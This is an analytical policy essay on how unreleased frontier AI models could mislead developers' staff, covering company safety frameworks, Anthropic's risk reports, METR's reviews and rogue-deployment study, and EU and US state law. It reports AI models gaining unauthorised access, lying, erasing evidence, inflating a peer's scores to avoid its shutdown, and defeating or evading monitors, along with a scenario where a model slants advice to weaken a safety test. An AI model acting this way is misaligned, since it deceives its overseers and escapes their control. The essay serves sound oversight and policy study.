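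Keeping models within a small group also makes that group more powerful. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that if regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, "the few with access would acquire great power". Leicht's *Locked Down* raises the fear that control could pass to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Both pieces are mainly concerned with what people would do with the models, but a model that misleads those people can also do more harm as they become more powerful.

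Supporters of secrecy have a strong case on cybersecurity. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on. Project Glasswing gave selected firms a head start on repairs, and Mint calls staggered release to trusted institutions "a good start". Semafor acknowledges that secret safety tests inspire little confidence, since nobody tests cars or medicines that way, but argues that the government has good reason to withhold what it learns about cyberattacks.

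Secrecy can even protect officials from manipulation. A foreign government that knew which model prepared a minister's briefings and what instructions the model followed could plant documents designed to mislead it. An agency can also vet, train and monitor its users, much as a developer can with its staff.

Vetting officials protects much less against a model's own influence. A security clearance is meant to identify people who might betray secrets, but a loyal analyst may trust a bad summary as readily as anyone else. Secrecy can also keep out people who would notice a fault. Anthropic says that realistic testing is harder because it has a limited view of how governments use its models.

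The two sides are partly arguing about different information. Publishing the software flaws that Mythos finds could help an attacker immediately, but publishing how often a model omits warnings from briefings would help an attacker very little. Even sensitive material could be shared beyond a single agency. Leicht accepts that some security controls are justified but wants to share power over the technology with the legislature and outside parties. A committee with the right clearances could then compare the minister's briefings with the reports behind them without making either public.

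## What developers and outside reviewers check

An AI company decides most of what anyone checks about its internal models. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. The features of a framework that matter most for a model's influence on staff are whether it lists manipulation and whether its rules apply before anyone outside the company has the model.

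### Manipulation in three safety frameworks

Google DeepMind added a separate threshold for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. DeepMind said the addition applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues continue that research.

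The threshold is about misuse, so it fits a person who uses a model to manipulate others much better than it fits a model that slants a safety summary for its own ends. DeepMind addresses that second possibility elsewhere in the framework, where it considers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The revised framework also tracks only dangers that meet several criteria, including that the harm would be sudden or irreversible. Propaganda plausibly does not meet that criterion,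 because a company that spots it can close the accounts responsible.

This approach is reasonable for persuasion of the public, but it does little to protect staff. Investigators looking for influence operations have no reason to examine the chats of an engineer who reads a misleading summary. The rules for model behaviour do apply in those chats, unless she is using a helpful-only version. But a company may find it much harder to undo a year of research decisions based on bad advice than to close a propagandist's account.

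Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no category for manipulation either. The company's February 2026 Risk Report covers four dangers: two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, automated research, and sabotage by AI models. The report addresses manipulation under sabotage, which Anthropic defines to include a model manipulating an organisation's decision-making in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

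| Developer | Manipulation as a tracked risk | Rules before outside release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, mainly as misuse by people | For large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds |
| OpenAI | Not since April 2025 | For major internal agents, with safeguards during development at the highest risk level |
| Anthropic | Only as a means of sabotage | Regular Risk Reports cover internal-only models |

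All three frameworks therefore apply to some extent before release. DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a deployment is acceptably safe) before it launches a model that has reached a relevant threshold. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use, but only for the thresholds on AI research. DeepMind also tracks manipulation, but it did not design its review of internal use around that risk.

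OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its staff use, if they are a large step up in capability. A model rated "High" in a tracked category needs safeguards before outside release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Persuasion no longer has a rating, so an extremely persuasive model would not trigger comparable measures.

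Anthropic's reporting depends least on model releases. It publishes a system card, which describes a model's tests, with each release, but it plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not it has released a model. Each Risk Report assesses the company's activities as a whole. These reports are therefore the best place to look for a developer's public assessment of how an internal model might influence the developer's own staff.

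### Influence on staff in the February report

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". Its analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 to staff before customers, as with its other leading models.

The rating is based on four claims. Anthropic's ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own. Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. And it can't reason privately or carry out complex long-term plans well enough to do much damage under monitoring. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the first three claims enough on its own to rule out dangerous goals.

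The first claim relies partly on experience with earlier models. Companies and the public had used Opus 4.5 widely, and Anthropic reasons that a model with harmful goals would probably have shown some warning signs during that use. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that this reasoning relies "crucially" on experience with a similar, not much weaker model. The reasoning could still apply to Model 2, because outsiders have used the similar Mythos 5. If a developer kept several generations of models internal, the latest publicly used model would become less and less like the one its staff were using.

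Anthropic lists eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. In two of them, a model weakens safety research, either by holding back effort broadly or by targeting particular projects. Others include hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping the company's control. In the eighth, a model distorts decisions in major governments. None is specifically about a model distorting the decisions of Anthropic's own executives.

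This is odd, since Anthropic's definition of sabotage would cover it. Suppose a model leaves six failures out of a summary and the executives launch its successor too early. If the omission served a dangerous aim, Anthropic could treat it as sabotage of safety research, because the failures are research results. If the model instead talked an executive out of funding the research at all, that would fit the definition but wouldn't fit any of the named pathways very well. Perhaps Anthropic thinks its staff know its models too well for this to work, or that its other safeguards would cover it. Either view is defensible, but it deserves an explicit argument like the one Anthropic makes about governments.

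The monitoring Anthropic describes also focuses mainly on code. It includes automatic review of how staff use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and checks on proposed changes to the company's software. Staff also notice problems informally in their daily work. Detecting manipulation in an executive's conversation with a model about a launch date would probably depend on that informal noticing, which is least reliable when the executive has no reason to be suspicious.

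Two of the four routes by which a model could steer a decision, deliberate misuse by people and sycophancy, get even less attention. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role, so it does not cover a manager who uses the company's assistant to mislead his colleagues. The February threat model mentions "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", which could include a flattering summary, but nearly all of the argument is about whether the model has dangerous goals, and a model without them might still keep unwelcome news from executives.

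Anthropic lists conditions under which it would no longer trust its argument, and two of them directly concern staff. One is that fewer than 25 technical employees have meaningful visibility into how a model behaves in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies. The other is that models do nearly all the important work in some critical safety or security function, without experts who routinely review it closely enough to spot serious problems. These are good warning signs because a company can check them without first detecting deception by a model. But the second depends on what counts as close review. A company could count an expert as a reviewer even if she reads only a model's summary of its own work, and so sees only what the model included.

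### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. In the August Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The August assessment includes Model 2 and a second internal model, Model 1, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to the Mythos models and not expected to be widely used even inside the company.

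Anthropic changed the rating because it had become less certain of its argument, not because it had found a harmful goal. According to thezvi, the company's step-by-step reasoning still led to "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution. Anthropic repeated the "low" rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and attributed it to uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents from two sets of tests. In three cases, which Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test where the Institute had deliberately given it internet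 access. In all these cases, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

No model persuaded an employee of anything in these incidents, so they are weak evidence about whether Claude would try to manipulate staff, but better evidence about whether Anthropic would notice. Part of the company's case for a low rating is that it monitors how its models behave and would see serious trouble. thezvi replies that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic found out only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI. An omission from a summary would be much harder to find in a later search than a break-in to a website, which leaves traces.

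The August report also defined the threat more narrowly than Anthropic had in February, when the company included innocent mistakes with high stakes. According to thezvi, the August threat model explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code and concentrated on intentional harm. There is a sensible reason for this, since misalignment and incompetence need different remedies. But much of the bad advice that staff are likely to receive comes from careless overclaiming, so a misalignment risk rating that excludes honest mistakes doesn't measure how far executives can trust what they read.

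thezvi's broader objection is to the list of eight pathways, which Anthropic uses again in August. If a company thinks of eight ways that things could go wrong and then builds defences against those eight, its success with them is weak evidence about a ninth. Steering the company's own executives could be such a ninth case. thezvi was still moderately reassured by the report overall, largely because Anthropic had disclosed so many of its own mistakes without having to. A company that wanted to hide bad news about its staff's reliance on Model 2 could have left Model 2 out altogether.

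The ratings have also become harder to trust, especially for internal models. According to Axios, Anthropic acknowledged in August that it was less confident about Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. When tests can't distinguish between models, a company has to rely more on the opinions of the people who use them.

### Sixteen employees and the model they use

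By February, two sets of research tasks could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was safely below Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On one set, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had set as the level below which it could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. On the other, it did about as well as the tests could measure.

Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, had more than a 50 per cent chance of becoming a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so. They said, among other things, that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself. Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low.

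METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this conclusion rested primarily on the survey. METR had seen the unpublished questions and identified several problems with them. One was that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50 per cent". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance of automating junior researchers within three months at 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded the same unanimous no, even though a 40 per cent chance is not a very low risk.

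Five of the 16 employees initially chose an option that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

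One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. In fact, 15 people said they thought the chance was below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The error was small, but Anthropic had only 16 answers to summarise.

The wording of the survey may have mattered more. The company told staff that their answers would be one of the main inputs into whether Opus 4.6 needed stricter treatment under its safety policy. It also presented the key question as one about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought both could lead staff to understate the model's abilities. It also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their work at all. In METR's own 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers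 down, but the programmers believed they had worked faster.

That trial suggests that asking staff about a model they rely on is circular, since the model's work shapes their opinion of it. Ordinary overclaiming by the model would make the survey too alarming on whether it could replace a researcher. Suppose Opus 4.6 often claims to have finished work that it hasn't, and an engineer believes it. She will overrate the model and be more likely to say that it could replace a researcher, which will make Anthropic more cautious.

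A model that deliberately performed below its ability would have the opposite effect. Anthropic looked for this in a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and saw no clear sign of it. The circularity would be much worse in a survey about trust. If Anthropic asked the same engineer whether she could rely on the model's summary of a safety test, her mistaken admiration would make the model look safer than it was. People who use a model every day know a lot about it that outsiders don't, so a company should ask them, but it can't use their confidence as the main evidence that the model is trustworthy.

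METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report, which is a fairly serious criticism of that report. METR also relied on public use in its review of the sabotage report, but Model 2 has not been used publicly.

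METR also questioned whether ruling out full automation was enough. It described a case in which AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only set the overall direction. Progress could still speed up enormously. People would also be choosing the direction based on analyses the models had written, which is where a misleading analysis would have the most influence.

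### When models help to grade models

Anthropic uses Claude both in the work it assesses for safety and in the assessments themselves. Training that rewards a model for gaining power or resources could give it dangerous goals. To check for this, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its training code and asked it to score every training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives. None of the environments it managed to grade scored above 18. When Anthropic tested the reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6, it used a version of Opus 4.5 to conduct the tests and ordinary Opus 4.6 to score the results.

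People couldn't read this much material, so using models is probably better than checking only a small sample. But a fault common to several Claude models could affect both the grader and the model it grades. In the study Kahn described, models sometimes inflated another model's scores to save it from shutdown. That is a reason for people to regrade some of the results by hand, though it doesn't show that Claude did anything similar for Anthropic.

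Claude also wrote a review that Anthropic included in its August report. thezvi notes that the review raised one of his own concerns, that a developer which knows what its tests measure may end up improving the scores more than the behaviour. A critical review from the developer's own model is useful because anyone can check whether its criticisms are right. It can't replace an outside review, because readers can't know which criticisms the model left out.

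Outside review of Anthropic's reports has been uneven. Anthropic (2025) invited METR to review its first report of this kind as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". METR then reviewed the February 2026 arguments on sabotage and on automated research. thezvi reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. He thinks it should do so next time. The August report, in which Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model and raised its risk rating, therefore had less formal outside review than the one before it.

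Even METR's earlier reviews were not fully independent. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement for its review on automated research, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been embarrassing. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

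### METR's examination of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared private information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly research was progressing.

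METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report. The companies could redact or anonymise anything confidential about themselves. They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It said the companies had removed several interesting details that did not meet that standard.

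A company could also withdraw without anyone being told, at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't be sure that the four named companies were the only ones that began. METR acknowledged that, because it needs good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These terms weaken the evidence, but a reviewer who refused all of them would probably have seen no internal models.

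METR's main question was whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

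A model that advises executives badly is not a rogue deployment, because the company knows it is running and has asked for its advice. The conclusion about hiding and shutdown therefore does little to rule out manipulation. An investigator can search the company's computers for unauthorised agents, but an authorised assistant that slants its summaries would look normal in that search.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or seem to complete them. Its examples of deception include lying to users, erasing evidence and discouraging people from investigating a falsehood. Discouraging investigation is a small case of steering someone's judgement, and it is worrying because it works against the check that would reveal the deception.

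METR gathered these incidents from published documents, from private reports by the companies, and from cheating it saw in its own tests. A collection like this shows that the behaviour happens, but not how often an ordinary employee encounters it, because companies differ in what they look for and what they report. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Most of the deception it saw was aimed at getting through the task at hand.

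The agents did well on tasks where progress was easy to check, and completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A long campaign to win over a suspicious executive would need all three, so these results are decent evidence against that scenario as of early 2026. They are much weaker evidence against an agent misleading an unsuspicious reader with a summary, which needs none of those skills.

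METR was fairly optimistic about monitoring. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so their reasoning can be read for signs of bad intent. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning should help most against manipulation when the model plans to mislead someone, but it may reveal nothing if the model has simply learned to put good news first.

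### Evaluators inside the companies

One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, to test the monitoring of its agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and planning. It thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration, which suggests that at least some staff wanted an outsider to look for faults in the monitoring.

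In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. It is unclear whether any evaluators have started work under these pledges, or on what terms. Access to a company's computer systems would let them repeat the kind of test METR's researcher carried out. To learn whether a model was influencing decisions, they would also need to see the summaries executives had read and the results behind them, and to talk to the people who made the decisions. A company may be more reluctant to show outsiders how it makes decisions than to let them test its software.

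METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, but a second report does not yet appear to be public. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale. That seems right for internal-only models, which never go on sale. A repeat would add most to what is known about influence on staff if METR also examined what people at the companies had come to believe because of their models, and whether those beliefs were true.

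## What the law requires for models used only inside

METR needed the consent of four AI companies to examine them from the inside, but a law can compel companies to disclose information. The laws that matter most for internal models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They differ in whether they cover models used only by their developer, whether they cover manipulation, and who outside the company gets information.

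| Law | Covers internal use? | Covers manipulation? | Who outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably, if the use is in the EU | Yes, including manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers" | The EU's AI Office, mostly about general procedures until release |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mainly for large developers | Only where it raises the risk of a catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
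| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on nearly the same terms | Much as in California | An office in the state's financial regulator, from 2027 |

### Internal use under the AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) has one set of rules for AI systems, such as an assistant with its tools and instructions, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for systems apply once a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a developer that gives a new assistant to its staff in Dublin appears to be putting it into service.

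Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, nevertheless calls the coverage of internal use an open question. One difficulty is that staff who use an assistant only in San Francisco are not using it in the Union. Pistillo considers two further ways the Act could apply, which are if a company in the EU uses the system or if someone in the EU uses its output. Under the second, a summary that a model wrote in California could bring the system under the Act if managers in Dublin acted on it. If only executives in California read the summary, the Act would be much harder to apply.

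Two exclusions for research cause more trouble. The first exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The second exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Staff at an AI company use internal models to build the next model, so the company could describe nearly all of that work as research. Pistillo reads both exclusions narrowly, so that the first covers only systems built for science alone and the second ends when staff start using the system for real work. Kwon and Casper agree, and say a model built to study a safety problem would qualify as research. They think using AI to speed up a commercial product shouldn't. This seems the more natural meaning of "sole purpose", but they describe the key boundaries as untested.

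Article 2 of the Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A system used only to prepare a European defence minister's briefings would fall outside the Act, even if it slanted them badly.

Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties apply to models placed on the market, which can include unreleased models. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential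 to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, confirms that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk.

The strongest internal models therefore seem to be covered, though the argument relies on a recital. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding in themselves. This one also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, and a developer could describe much of its internal use that way.

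### Manipulation in the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies to both putting a system into service and using it, so it can apply to an internal assistant.

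The prohibition would still be difficult to apply inside a developer. An executive who launches a product early because a summary left out six failures may well have made a decision she would otherwise have avoided. But somebody would also have to show that significant harm was likely and that the omission was a deceptive technique, which is doubtful if the model was careless or sycophantic. The company would be both offender and victim, so it would have little reason to complain.

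Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those that don't sign must show this in some other way. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks from any model with systemic risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory that has dropped persuasion from its own safety framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, must therefore still assess harmful manipulation under the Code.

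The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The second group closely resembles high-leverage users. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect, which fits the case of an executive who consults the same assistant every day. But "strategic" and "targeting" describe a deliberate campaign much better than they describe flattery or a careless summary. In practice, signatories may also focus on the public. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories discussed realistic scenarios, and its examples are chatbots, applications and widely distributed content.

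Some of the Code's duties begin long before release. If a developer realises on 1 March that a model it is training will pass the Act's computing threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 March. If it has signed the Code, it must confirm its safety framework within another four weeks, by 12 April, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when the model gets new tools or more people get access to it. The Code allows a signatory to continue developing or using a model, including internally, only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

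Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and normally also give the AI Office a detailed Model Report with its test results. Kwon and Casper conclude that for an internal-only model the regulator mainly receives the framework, which describes the company's procedures only at a high level. This seems to conflict with Recital 97. If putting an internal system into service counts as placing its model on the market, the Model Report should be due when staff in the EU start using the system. A regulator or court would have to settle which reading is right.

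### California's rules on internal use

California's law is much clearer about internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2026.

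A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of that risk. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

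The public can't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act and limits access to officials who need the information. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts in 2025 and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. California's definition excludes internal use, which the law covers through separate, confidential reporting duties.

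The law therefore treats restricted access much more like public release than internal-only deployment. A large developer that licenses a new model to one bank must publish a summary of the model's catastrophic risks, as it would if it released the model to millions of people. This requirement does not apply if the outside party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a Pentagon contract could weaken these duties for a model supplied to officials.

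The summaries could also repeat errors that a model introduced. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which is fair to people who have been deceived. If a model left bad results out of its report to the executives, and they reasonably believed the report, they could give the state the same misleading account without breaking this rule.

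### When manipulating staff counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the size of the harm and by how the harm comes about. A developer's work with a model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

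- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Manipulation of staff can be a step towards any of these. A model that persuaded an engineer to copy it to an outside server would have evaded its developer's control, and the risk would count if mass casualties could foreseeably follow. Blackmail could count as extortion, and a lie that secured a payment could count as theft by false pretence, but only if the model acted without meaningful oversight and the possible harm was large enough. A fall in the company's share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, because the law excludes lost equity.

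Most of the ways a model is likely to steer staff fall outside the definition. A model that persuades a manager to fund the wrong project has done none of the three things on the list. Fifty slanted summaries that gradually weaken a company's safety research are hard to describe as a single incident, even if they eventually do enormous harm. A slanted summary might count as evading control if the model slanted it to escape a restriction, but not if the slant came from carelessness.

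The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Together with the EU's national security exclusion, this puts much official use of AI outside both laws. There are reasons for the exclusions, since a state should have little role in supervising federal agencies, but they leave AI systems that advise ministers or generals largely to the government's own checks.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers in California

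A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a model escapes control.

The fourth does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This part of the law comes closest to covering manipulation of staff by a misaligned model. A model that persuaded a safety researcher to switch off a monitor by lying about the monitor's faults could easily meet the definition before anybody was hurt.

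The developer's report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Officials may pass the report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual report that combines and anonymises the information about incidents.

Whistleblowers can also bring information out. The California Labor Code gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person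 who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

These protections work only if someone realises something is wrong. An employee can't report that a model has misled her if she hasn't noticed. A colleague in sales who does notice isn't a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reports a violation. The maximum penalty for a company is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the law counts as large, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine does.

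### New York, Illinois and federal law

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Kwon and Casper analysed in January 2026 closely follows California's law. It requires the same kind of framework and confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules, and its law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

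Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's start date, with registration from November 2026. So in December 2026, New York could know which large developers it would supervise, but the reporting duties had not begun.

Neither state checks the summaries independently. The audits that Illinois's SB 315 provides for could help if auditors saw the test results and records behind a summary. An auditor who received only the summary would have no more information than the state.

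Federal law has offered less. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill's wording covers developers that release nothing, but its sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying. Kwon and Casper point out that this ban has no effect on a company that uses its model only internally. Early government access under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and tied to a planned release, so it might never apply to an internal-only model.

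### Three gaps and what has changed since January

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps, the first of which is unclear scope. The California and New York laws both refer to models that are used "extensively" inside a company, but neither defines the word. It could depend on the number of users, the months of use or how much the company relies on the results. If ten executives consult a model before every major decision, its use might count as extensive when measured by reliance but not by number of users.

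The second gap is that assessments describe a model at one moment, while internal models keep changing. A public product has versions that customers depend on, so there are natural points to test it. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be considerably more capable, although no single change looked important enough to report. The Code of Practice requires new tests when a model's abilities or tools change materially, which works better than a fixed schedule, but the developer decides which changes are material.

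The third is regulators' lack of information. A regulator may not know that an internal model exists, because there is no release to alert outsiders. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to establish that a law applies, but can't demand that information until they have established that it does. Incident reports don't solve this, because they reveal failures but not the ordinary use that came before them.

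Changes during 2026 have narrowed the third gap most. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. New York's register will at least identify the developers. Both measures are more useful to a regulator who already suspects a problem than to one who doesn't know what to ask for. The EU's two-week notification could alert the Commission to a large model early, but the Commission describes the duties that apply during development as covering models intended for the market. Anthropic says it never intended to release Model 2, so the notification duty is least certain for a model of that kind.

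The other two gaps seem largely unchanged since January. Neither the Commission's new powers nor New York's register clarifies what counts as extensive internal use or which changes to a model are material. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay probably matters little for an assistant that advises executives, because those rules cover particular uses such as hiring.

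Kwon and Casper acknowledge good reasons for some of the gaps. A strict definition of internal deployment could burden ordinary experiments, and a regulator that holds a company's test data could leak its trade secrets. They note that nuclear and drug regulators inspect confidential work before a product is used, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why AI regulators see so little.

### A safety test weakened on a model's advice

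Suppose a company's unreleased model advises executives on a 200-task test that checks whether new models deceive their users. The model describes the test's cost in detail but leaves out that the test has caught faults other tests missed, and the executives cut it to 40 tasks. Four months later, a researcher compares the advice with the original records and finds the omission. No flawed model has reached customers and nobody has been hurt.

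In California, the company's first problem is the shorter test. If the company promised 200 tasks in its published framework, running fewer is a violation unless it changes the framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. This is the only way the public might learn something quickly, and it applies regardless of why the model gave slanted advice. But the company could simply repeat the model's argument about cost as its justification. If it promised only "appropriate testing", it may not have to publish anything.

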